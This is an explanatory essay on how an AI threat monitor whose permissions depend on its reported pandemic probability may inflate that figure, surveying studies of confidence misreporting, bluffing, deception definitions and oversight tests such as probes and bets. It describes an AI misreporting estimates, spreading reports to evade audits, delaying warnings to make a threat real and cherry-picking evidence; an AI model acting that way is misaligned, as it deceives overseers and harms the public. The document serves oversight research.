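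The language models could sometimes find these intervals. When told how many there should be, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct one in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. But when the receiver had already learned to read the messages, vagueness was rewarded less than openness. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness were rewarded more. A threshold gate does reward vagueness, because a report of 0.20 earns the AI more when overseers can't tell what the AI believes.

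An accuracy reward penalizes exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's model. Senders still exaggerate, and receivers mark their claims down. The sender can't stop exaggerating, because the receiver would mark down an honest claim too. When the true number is low, the receiver can work it out from the inflated claim. Senders with high numbers all make the highest possible claim, so the receiver can't recover their exact numbers. Fewer senders do this as the penalty for lying grows.

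At a threshold gate, reports bunch at 0.20 instead, because the AI gains nothing from a higher figure. With G at 1 and λ at 100, a report of 0.20 could come from a belief of 0.11 or 0.19, and overseers can't tell which by subtracting a correction. If beliefs between 0.10 and 0.20 were equally common, overseers could work out that the average was 0.15, but they would still have to treat every cluster in that range alike.

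They could still correct the decision without working out the AI's true belief. If they raise the threshold to 0.30, the AI inflates only beliefs above 0.20, so the gate opens for the clusters they intended. This requires them to know G. If the AI gained nothing from the gate and reported honestly, the links would stay open at beliefs between 0.20 and 0.30, with an expected loss of up to 10 units per cluster. A larger disagreement also requires a larger correction. For the monitor that would act above 0.05, the threshold would have to be about 0.59, and an honest AI with a belief of 0.50 could not act.

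Overseers could at least tell from a long record that something was wrong, because an AI that inflates in this way never reports figures between 0.10 and 0.20 and reports exactly 0.20 suspiciously often. To hide this pattern, the AI could scatter its reports a little above the threshold. If it believes 0.12 and reports 0.21, it loses 0.81 units for inaccuracy, which is still less than the 1 unit it gains by passing the threshold. Overseers could then check how often a pandemic followed reports of about 0.20, though serious clusters are too rare to give a quick answer.

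Overseers may also discount an AI's threat estimates too little, even when they know it has an incentive to inflate them. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted messages too much despite knowing what the sender stood to gain.

If discounting works so poorly, the designers might abandon the gate and let the AI decide. In a worked example, Kartik compares the information a receiver loses by listening to an exaggerating sender with the control it loses by handing over the decision. Handing over the decision can be better when the penalty for lying is small and the two sides nearly agree. But in his numerical results, listening is better at any level of disagreement once the weight on lies is at least a quarter of the weight on wrong actions. The case for keeping a gate therefore depends on how heavily the designers can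 penalize false reports.

### The shape of the gate

The designers can also change the gate itself. The sharp threshold causes much of the trouble because a small change in the report can bring the whole gain. If the share of links the AI may close instead equals its report, and permission to close all of them is still worth 1 unit, then v is 1. With λ at 100, the AI then exaggerates by only 0.005, compared with up to 0.10 at the sharp threshold.

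The smooth gate's drawback is a slow response. At a belief of 0.30, the designers would like to close every link, which they calculate would do 10 units of good on average, but the gate lets the AI close only about 30% of them. Even if protection rose in proportion to the links closed, that would do only about 3 units of good. In reality, a pathogen needs only one open port, so partial closure might do almost nothing except reduce trade.

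A steeper slope makes permissions respond faster but brings back some of the inflation. If permissions rise from nothing at 0.15 to everything at 0.25, v is 10 and the AI may exaggerate by up to 0.05. A sharp threshold has the same effect if the designers keep its location secret, because an AI that thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 expects its permissions to rise along the same slope. Boutilier likewise concludes that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. The protection would also weaken as the AI saw which reports crossed the threshold.

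Another option is to cap what an open gate allows. For example, the AI could close links for three days, after which a person must approve any extension. Because the width of the band is proportional to the square root of G, a cap that removes three quarters of the gain only halves the band. To reduce the width from 0.10 to 0.01 without raising λ, the cap would have to remove 99% of the gain. A permission that small may be of little use in a real emergency, especially if the people who could extend it are slow to respond.

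A fixed limit on the AI's permissions removes the gain from inflating, because no report can widen it, but the limit also holds when the danger is overwhelming. At a belief of 0.90, closing the links would do 70 units of good on average, yet the AI could only issue advisories. A health official could close the links instead. But if the official acts on the AI's figure without also looking at the evidence, an AI that wants the links closed still gains by inflating its report.

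These designs can be combined, since one AI may hold many powers. A fixed limit suits a power that would be worth a lot to the AI but adds little in an emergency, such as permission to delete its own activity logs. A slow response could do great harm when transport links need to be closed, so for that power the designers might accept a sharp threshold with a time limit and put most of their effort into making the AI count lost trade correctly.

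## The closest tested case: AI agents that misstate their confidence

The calculations so far assume an AI that always picks the report that earns it the most. The closest evidence on whether real systems do this comes from a slightly different kind of gate, where the AI estimates its own ability rather than an outside danger. For example, a coding agent might state how likely its change is to work, and make the change without a person's approval only if that figure is high enough. As with threat estimates, a higher figure gives the AI more freedom.

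### Helpful, calibrated and autonomous

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent that can misstate its confidence. For each task, the agent picks an action and reports a probability that the action will succeed. The agent knows the true probability, but its overseer does not. A gate uses the report to decide whether the action may go ahead. The agent earns a proper score for accuracy, plus the task's reward if the gate approves. The weights on these two parts correspond to λ and G, so the pressure to inflate follows the same formulas as at the pandemic monitor's gate.

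Lovén and colleagues prove that the agent cannot always be helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. A *helpful* agent picks the action with the highest task reward, a *calibrated* agent reports the true probability for every task, and an *autonomous* agent has everything it proposes approved by the gate. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and the best action for some task has a 0.60 chance of success. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated picks that action and reports 0.60. The gate then rejects the action, so the agent isn't autonomous. The proof needs only two assumptions, that some of the best actions have a chance of success below the threshold and that the agent gets the best accuracy score only by reporting the true probability.

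This proof does not involve incentives. A gate exists to refuse some requests, so it will sometimes refuse an honest agent that always proposes the best action. The agent's incentive determines which of the three properties it gives up. The agent can accept the refusal, report 0.70 instead of 0.60, or propose a smaller change that has a 0.95 chance of working. The pandemic monitor has no honest equivalent of the smaller change, because choosing a milder response does not make a cluster more likely to become a pandemic.

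Calibration for every task is a stricter standard than most audits apply. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.60 chance of success and half have a 0.90 chance. An agent that reports 0.75 for all of them is right on average, so it passes an audit that compares reports with success rates, and the gate approves every task. As Lovén and colleagues point out, the reports contain no information about the decision. The monitor could do the same by reporting 0.20 for a group of clusters when half have a 0.12 chance of becoming a pandemic and half have a 0.28 chance. Because 20 in 100 would become pandemics, overseers who checked the record would find nothing wrong.

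The designers can raise the threshold to cancel the inflation, as in the monitor's case. Lovén and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the right approvals if every task is worth the same to the agent and the gain is not too large. With λ at 100 and a gate meant to open at 0.20, the limit on the gain is 64 units. Above that, even a threshold of 1 fails, because an AI with a belief just below 0.20 would benefit from claiming certainty.

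The assumption most worth dropping is that the system that benefits from approval also writes the report. Lovén and colleagues suggest a separate critic, trained only for accuracy, whose estimate goes to the gate. This is the same remedy as giving the monitor's gate a separate model's estimate, and the gate would still refuse some tasks. The critic must know everything relevant that the acting agent knows. Making its typical error ten times smaller cuts its accuracy penalty about a hundredfold, but cuts the number of tasks on the wrong side of the threshold only about tenfold, so a critic with a tiny penalty can still make a noticeable number of wrong approvals.

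The other solution forces the agent to report honestly and passes the refused tasks to a competent person or system. It assumes that some mechanism can block false reports, but finding such a mechanism is most of the problem.

### What happens when approval is rewarded

To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues gave 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and coding to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They sampled up to 32 answers to each question and measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the words it produced. A selection program then kept the answer with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier score against the correct answer with a bonus for passing the gate. The researchers ran the experiment with 540 combinations of sample size, bonus, threshold and random seed.

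Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers roughly halved the average Brier penalty. With a bonus four times the accuracy weight, the penalty was 41% higher than with no bonus. Confidence also bunched just above the threshold, as the theory predicts. On questions the model usually got wrong, with a threshold of 0.70, about 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 19% when the program had only one answer to choose from. The bunching disappeared when the program picked answers at random. Lovén and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, and all five of their predictions held again.

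One of the five, the largest effect in the study, is weaker evidence than it looks. Confidence was far more inflated on hard questions than on easy ones, but this was also true when the program picked answers at random, so the effect mostly reflects ordinary overconfidence on hard questions.

The model in this experiment produced answers with varying confidence, and the program kept those with the highest payoff, so the model never decided to exaggerate. The result suggests that training could favour inflated reports without the model intending to deceive, but Lovén and colleagues did not train a model to test this. They had also asked the model to state its confidence. It gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, whether or not the answers were correct.

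### Whether a reputation keeps an agent honest

An agent that works for the same person repeatedly could lose future work by exaggerating its confidence. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask whether that risk is enough to keep it honest. In their model, a user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an agent to do it. The fee is less of a burden to her than the effort, but the agent may fail. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, and nobody scores its stated confidence for accuracy.

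Each task is either easy or hard for the agent. In the experiments, the agent has a 0.85 chance of success on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one, and the user does better by delegating only if the chance is above 0.60. The agent knows which kind of task it faces and reports either high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it has high ability, meaning that more of its tasks are easy.

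The agent's reputation consists of her beliefs about its honesty and ability, and a single report can push those beliefs in opposite directions. If strategic agents always claim high confidence, a report of low confidence shows that the agent is honest, but also suggests that it often meets hard tasks.

Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds and prove that honest reporting cannot last. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then falsely report confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

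How often it bluffs depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose one failure would lose it the user's trust, and let δ be the weight it puts on the current fee, with 1 − δ on the next one. A bluff on a hard task earns the current fee but loses the next with probability 0.85. A truthful report gives up the current fee and secures the next. The agent therefore bluffs every time if

δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

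which means a δ above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It doesn't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to excusing failures.

A strong reputation increases the incentive to bluff. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future. But the user may instead stop trusting the agent after any confident report she acts on, even if the agent succeeds. In that case, the agent bluffs on every hard task only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

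The user sees how the agent performs only if she delegates the task. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, so that she does the task herself. If the agent can report only high or low confidence, a low report on a hard task is true. On a finer scale, the same motive could lead to a false report. For example, an agent with a 0.65 chance of success might claim 0.50 to avoid a test it could fail.

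Arghal and colleagues also prove that a strategic agent may report low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. She would do so only if she thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest, because honest agents always report easy tasks as easy. In these cases the agent also claims high confidence on some hard tasks.

### A language model in the agent's place

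Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it its exact chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest misjudgement of its ability. They asked for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one for each combination of 25 reputations and four values of δ. Among the 3,999 valid reports, the model claimed high confidence in 98.3% of those on easy tasks and 56.0% of those on hard ones.

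The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its report need not match the truth and that its aim was to maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore shows how often the model bluffs when instructed to pursue the fee, and doesn't show that it would bluff unprompted. The rate also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across five versions of the prompt, so the headline result is the lowest of the five.

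Even so, the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. At the highest δ, a strategic agent should have bluffed on every hard task, but the model did so on 72% of them. This was partly because it underestimated how often the user would accept a confident report. When she was certain to accept one, its average prediction was 68%. An AI with access to a gate's threshold would not have this uncertainty, so it might inflate its threat estimates more readily than this model bluffed.

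The model also answered real mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, once when asked plainly and once inside the game. This time it had to judge its own chance of being right. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
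| Share correct when confidence was at least 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.10 to 0.19. Only about a third of that increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from the model getting more questions wrong inside the game, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The third row of the table is better evidence of distortion. The model's confidence became much worse at predicting which answers were right, and a user who relied on its most confident reports would have been wrong about twice as often.

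Arghal and colleagues calculate from the bluffing rates in the first experiment that a user who believes the reports loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. The calculation assumes an idealised user and that strategic agents bluff fully in the second round, so the exact percentages mean little outside the model.

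### Confidence that does not track competence

An AI can also misstate its confidence because it is a poor judge of its own ability, or because statements about confidence affect its behaviour whether or not they are true. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested the second possibility. They interrupted reasoning models just before the models committed to an answer and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". Each model then continued, either answering alone or calling a tool for help. The reasoning before the insertion was identical for both sentences.

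Across nine open-weight models and two question sets, with about 1,000 questions per test, a sentence expressing doubt typically raised the rate of tool calls by 20.6 percentage points compared with one expressing confidence. The difference was between 53 and 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. When a sentence changed the typical model's decision, the change was for the better only 42% of the time, meaning that the model sought help with a question it had got wrong alone or stopped seeking help with one it had got right. That was 2 points better than changing the same number of decisions at random.

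Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the sentences themselves, so the experiment does not measure how accurate a model's own statements of confidence are. The models' use of the tool partly reflected whether they needed help. In 17 of 18 tests with no sentence inserted, they called the tool more often on questions they could not answer, though the typical difference was only 5.6 points. Most of the change in behaviour caused by the inserted sentences was not an improvement.

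If a monitor that reasons in words wrote an inflated probability into its own reasoning, it might then plan as though the figure were true. This makes it harder to distinguish a false report from a false belief.

### A policy that ignores stated confidence

Overseers could respond by giving an AI's stated confidence no direct role in setting its authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a policy that bases this authority mainly on the AI's validated record and the risk of relying on it. The policy mixes the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process, rather than approving or refusing an action. If the AI recommended putting 80% of a fund into shares, the validated process recommended 40%, and the AI had a weight of 0.25, the fund would put 50% into shares. The weight changes as evidence about the AI accumulates.

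In simulations, Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones, including a threshold on stated confidence. His policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated process did better. All six policies received the same information, but Dixon judged them by the objective his own policy is built to maximise, which gives it an advantage.

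The proposal offers limited help with threat estimates. Dixon's AI supplies probabilities about the state of the world as well as a confidence score, and his policy still treats those probabilities as evidence. The monitor's 0.20 is the same kind of probability, so a policy that ignored the monitor's stated confidence could still respond to an inflated 0.20, unless overseers already had reason to discount it based on the monitor's past record. Dixon's policy also needs a validated alternative to fall back on, which a health authority may not have for a new pathogen.

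### Why reputation is weaker for threat estimates

The basic conflict between accuracy and permission applies directly to threat estimates as well as task confidence, but checking results does much less to keep threat estimates accurate. A coding agent can finish hundreds of tasks in a week, and tests will show which of its changes worked. A bound proved by Lovén and colleagues implies that about 940 known outcomes are enough to distinguish a report of 0.20 from a true rate of 0.12 with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The usual statistical approximation gives a number closer to 220. If there were ten serious clusters a year, collecting even 220 outcomes would take 22 years.

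Each outcome also provides less evidence of misreporting than in the Confidence Game. There, an agent that claims a 0.85 chance of success fails 15% of the time if the claim is true and 85% of the time if it is bluffing, so one failure multiplies the odds that it bluffed by 85/15, or about 5.7. If the monitor reports a 0.20 chance of a pandemic, no pandemic follows 80% of the time if the report is honest and 88% of the time if the true figure is 0.12. The absence of a pandemic therefore multiplies the odds of inflation by only 1.1. It would take 19 such outcomes in a row to provide as much evidence against the monitor as one failure provides against the agent.

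Even this assumes that opening the gate doesn't affect the outcome. If the links are closed and no pandemic follows, nobody can tell whether the closure prevented one or the alarm was false. In the Confidence Game, a bluff exposes the agent to a test, and a low report lets it avoid one. At the monitor's gate, an inflated report can remove the test, while an honest report of 0.12 leaves the links open. A pandemic will follow in 12 of 100 such cases, and overseers may blame the monitor for missing it. That could push a monitor concerned about its reputation to inflate its reports.

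A monitor that expects to need the gate only once in a decade also has little reason to protect its credibility for the next time, much like an agent in the Confidence Game with a δ close to 1. Overseers could build up a record faster by asking it for forecasts they can check every week, such as the next week's case counts. That record would tell them a good deal about its ability but less about its honesty, because it gains nothing by inflating a forecast that doesn't open the gate. A long record of accurate forecasts might even make overseers more willing to excuse a false alarm, and a strategic agent bluffs most when they are.

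None of these experiments varied a threat estimate that controls an AI's permissions, and apparently no published experiment has. The evidence that an AI would inflate such an estimate is therefore either theoretical or an analogy from task confidence. Researchers could adapt the mathematics test to data from past outbreaks, with and without a gate. They would also need a version that describes the gate but gives the model no benefit for opening it, to separate the gate's effect from that of a longer prompt.

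## Misreporting, false belief and a threat made real

The pandemic monitor's gate opens at 0.20, whatever the reason for the estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.12, but the gate receives 0.20. The AI may be misreporting its belief, may believe something false, or may have made the danger worse, so that 0.20 is now correct. Overseers need to know which happened, because a penalty for false reports does nothing about a false belief that the AI reports sincerely.

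### Three ways to reach 0.20

In *report manipulation*, the AI believes the chance is 0.12 but reports 0.20 to open the gate. Its other decisions still follow the lower number, so if it also reserves hospital beds, it reserves only as many as a 0.12 chance justifies. Overseers who compare its report with its actions would see an alarming estimate alongside modest preparations.

In *belief corruption*, the AI comes to believe the chance is 0.20 because a higher belief opens the gate. It might put too much trust in a pathogen model that predicts fast spread. It then reserves beds for a 0.20 chance, so its preparations match its report. An honest mistake looks the same from outside, and the only difference is that the gate did not influence the belief.

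In a *manufactured threat*, the AI raises the actual danger. Suppose a prompt warning to ferry operators would keep the probability at 0.12, but the monitor withholds the warning until more infected passengers have travelled. The evidence now supports 0.20, and the monitor can close the links. It gains the same 7 units as from a false report, but incurs no penalty for misreporting because its report is true. Overseers see an accurate forecast and a late warning. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a human example in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, in which Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. Like the monitor, Bob can make a true report, because his garage did burn down.

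### When a high estimate is deceptive

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, defines deception using causal diagrams with more than one agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
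3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention here refer only to behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be content with the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees only that choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller that retreats is attacked and gets 1. If it defends, the opponent takes it for a strong one and holds back, so it gets 2. If the opponent were going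 to hold back whatever the signaller did, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, and its bluff meets all three conditions.

In the monitor's case, S is the AI and T is a health official who opens the gate when she receives a report of 0.20. Let φ be "the AI's evidence supports a probability of at least 0.20". (An automatic gate could not be T, because the definition applies to agents that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects, and a fixed rule does not change.)

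Report manipulation meets the definition. The official opens the gate, but she would have kept it shut if she had known the evidence supported only 0.12. The AI plans on 0.12, so it does not believe φ. If the gate were certain to open anyway, the AI would do at least as well by reporting 0.12. But if the official expected the inflation and corrected for it, she would have no false belief, and the AI would only have attempted to deceive her.

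Belief corruption does not meet the definition of deception when the AI makes its report, because by then the AI believes φ, but an earlier decision might meet it. Suppose the AI believes 0.12 and adjusts its own forecasting model so that it will later believe 0.20. It doesn't believe φ when it makes the adjustment, so the adjustment can be deceptive even though the later report is sincere. If the false belief develops gradually in training, without such a decision, there is no deception, but the official is just as wrong about the danger.

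Manufacturing a threat can deceive the official about its cause, but not about φ, which is true. She may assume that the monitor passed on its warnings promptly, and she might have kept the gate shut if she had known that it hadn't.

### What three tests would show

Overseers can check whether the AI acts on the number it reports, whether an internal measurement of its belief matches the report, and whether its estimate falls when they remove the gate and keep the evidence the same. If these tests worked perfectly, they would give the following results.

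| Why the gate received 0.20 | Number the AI acts on | Internal measurement | Estimate without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report manipulation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Belief corruption | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12, unless the false belief has become permanent |
| Honest mistake | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Manufactured threat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are identical. To tell an honest mistake from a danger the AI caused, overseers would need a separate estimate from the same evidence. That estimate should be 0.12 if the AI was mistaken and 0.20 if the danger is real. They would also need to examine what the AI did before the danger rose.

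### Does the AI act on its report?

A bet can reveal whether an AI believes the probability it reports. Suppose a bet pays 5 points if a pandemic occurs and loses 1 point if not. An AI that puts the probability at 0.20 expects to gain 0.20 points by accepting, while one that puts it at 0.12 expects to lose 0.28. If the AI reports 0.20 but declines the bet, it is probably not using 0.20 to make decisions.

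This works only if the AI's answers and decisions come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder tested whether they do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), using nine models in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per area, some about probabilities and others about decisions, including bets. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's answers and checked whether that number predicted its other answers.

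For the most capable models it did, ranking cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, asking for the probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

Small mismatches are still normal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reasoned that if a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model has about a diagnosis, its decision should not improve predictions of that diagnosis. They tested four model configurations on four medical tasks, and the decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations. Including it reduced prediction error by an average of 5–6% for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A refused bet may also reflect how the question was asked. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed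 a higher level of belief to act when the choice was framed as a bet.

Neither experiment gave the models a reason to misreport, and Yamin and colleagues warn that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. The monitor could accept a losing bet to make its report look sincere. At a belief of 0.12, the bet above loses 0.28 units for every unit at risk, while an open gate gains the AI 7 units. The bluff is worthwhile unless overseers make the AI risk more than 25 units.

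That calculation also assumes closing the links does not affect the outcome of the bet. If closure can prevent the pandemic, overseers might cancel the bet whenever the gate opens, but then the AI could accept the bet at no risk. Better evidence comes from decisions the AI makes before it knows anyone will compare them with its report, such as how many beds to reserve.

### Can overseers measure the belief directly?

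A *probe* is a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes can find information that a model's answers leave out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a conclusion is valid, so it is right exactly half the time. A probe still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes were more accurate than models' stated beliefs in four of five comparisons.

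*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) provides the closest evidence for a threat monitor. Probes on a forecasting model recovered a well-calibrated measure of the model's confidence, which its stated probabilities distorted. The probes also tracked the influence of evidence that the model left out of its written reasoning.

However, a model's report can differ from a probe's reading without the model lying. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence captures only part of a model's internal signal, so the difference could arise when the model puts its confidence into words. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained to detect truth may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is.

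Probes are also less reliable on models that have learned to hide something. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal a belief or behaviour. One group, for example, privately assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers confirmed the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning.

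They then tested two probes and a classifier that used the probabilities of the models' answers. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of lies and of honest statements that a detector classifies correctly. Chance is 0.50. Each detector's median score was 0.81–0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

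The monitor's overseers have a harder task than telling truth from falsehood, because they also need to distinguish a threat estimate of 0.12 from one of 0.20. If the AI's belief has been corrupted, even a perfect probe would find nothing wrong, because the AI really does believe 0.20.

### Does the estimate fall without the gate?

If the AI estimates 0.20 with the gate and 0.12 without it, on the same evidence, the gate probably affected the estimate. This resembles a test for intention by Ward and colleagues, who guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. For example, a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an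 ambulance.

Ward and colleagues also give a case that the test misjudges. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention to the danger. Telling the monitor that its report no longer controls anything could likewise change its estimate for an unrelated reason, for example because the monitor suspects it is being tested.

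Overseers could help to rule out such explanations by reversing the gate, so that the monitor gets the same permissions for an estimate of 0.05 or less. An AI that wants the permissions would then understate the danger, while one that is merely alarmist would still overstate it. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a preference for false statements is evidence of deceit only if the model favours those that benefit it over those that do not. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system makes the trade and denies it without trying to mislead anyone.

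Removing the gate does not distinguish report manipulation from belief corruption, because the estimate can fall in both cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, has a similar problem. It treats the answer a model gives consistently without pressure as its belief, and compares this with what the model states under pressure. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a prompt can sometimes appear to change the belief itself, in which case both answers might be sincere.

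A monitor can also keep inflating its estimates after overseers remove the gate. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door, in which case it might continue even when its owner is clearly sceptical. A monitor could similarly learn in training to report 0.20 and continue to do so without the gate, which would make the inflation look like an honest mistake. To tell the difference, overseers would need to compare the monitor with a copy trained without a gate.

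### An AI that looks only for alarming evidence

An AI can report sincerely and still choose its evidence to open the gate. If it starts at 0.12 and interprets test results correctly, its possible beliefs after a test must also average 0.12, weighted by how likely each result is. But it can choose a test that often raises its belief to exactly 0.20, which is enough to open the gate. The broad test described earlier does this for 60 clusters in 100 and rules out a pandemic for the other 40. No test could open the gate more often, because reaching 0.20 more than 60% of the time would push the average above 0.12.

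None of the three tests detects this. The AI acts on 0.20, a probe would find 0.20, and its estimate stays at 0.20 without the gate because the evidence has not changed. The AI also does not deceive the official about φ, since φ is true, but she may wrongly assume that it chose the most informative test.

To detect the problem, overseers have to remove the gate before the AI chooses its evidence. Suppose the AI is also rewarded for accuracy, using a Brier score with a weight of 100, and closing the links does not affect whether a pandemic occurs elsewhere. Over 100 clusters, the narrow test earns it 160 units more for accuracy, but the broad test earns it 350 units more through closures. It therefore picks the broad test, but would pick the narrow one if the gate were removed.

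An AI might also fail to account for how it selected its evidence. If it checks only hospitals that have reported unusual pneumonia and treats them as typical, it will believe the threat is greater than it is. A separate estimator given the same data could make the same mistake unless it was also told how the AI chose the hospitals.

If the AI sees both reassuring and alarming evidence but reports only the alarming part, it can deceive the official without saying anything false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites research in which language models used strategic phrasing to change how people might interpret legislation while staying literally accurate. Overseers therefore need a record of everything the AI looked at, including the results it left out of its report.

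### An estimate that changes with the wording

A language model may estimate 0.12 when asked "How likely is a pandemic?" and 0.20 when asked "How serious is the risk of a pandemic?". *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence is sensitive to wording, yet most benchmarks use only one version of each question. The effect varies between models. When Yamin and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored on squared error, Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed substantially. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's changed about as much as they did when the original question was simply repeated.

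A model can reason its way to different answers even when the wording stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning the model had produced. A single report of 0.20 might therefore be a chance result from a model that usually estimates 0.12.

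Overseers can average out this variation by asking the question in many neutral ways, with and without the gate. If rewording typically moves the estimate by 0.05, the average of 100 versions would typically be off by about 0.005, so a difference of 0.08 between the two conditions would be obvious.

The AI could also exploit the variation by asking itself the question in several ways and reporting the highest answer. If it still bases its plans on 0.12, this is report manipulation. But if no single number predicts its decisions, as may be true of weaker models, there may be no fact about whether it is lying or mistaken. Overseers can still measure how much the gate raises its reports.

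### A number raised as a precaution

A forecaster might believe 0.12 but report 0.20 because missing a pandemic would be much worse than a false alarm. The threshold already accounts for this difference. By the designers' figures, closing the links before a pandemic saves a net 80 units, while closing them unnecessarily loses 20. That four-to-one ratio implies a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 0.20. A forecaster that also raises its estimate counts the harm of a missed pandemic twice. If it adds 0.08 to every estimate, the links close when it actually believes 0.12, which is too early by the designers' figures.

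Capable models seem able to separate how likely an event is from how bad each kind of error would be. Smolin and Wilder described this decision in three ways: as a 20% threshold, as a missed event being four times as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1. They did the same for three other thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compare in detail, came closest to following the instructed threshold in all three versions, but it had no incentive to act sooner.

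The precautionary report can be deceptive even if the AI's motives are good. If the AI plans on 0.12 but reports 0.20 to get the official to act, and she takes the figure as an ordinary probability, the report meets all three conditions for deception. If they both understand that the figure includes a safety margin, the report isn't deceptive, because she has no false belief.

Removing the gate would probably lower the estimate whether the AI was being cautious or wanted more authority, so overseers could not use that test to distinguish the two. They could instead let the official close the links when the AI reports an estimate of at least 0.20. An AI that wants the links closed would still inflate its estimate, but one that wants only the authority for itself would not.

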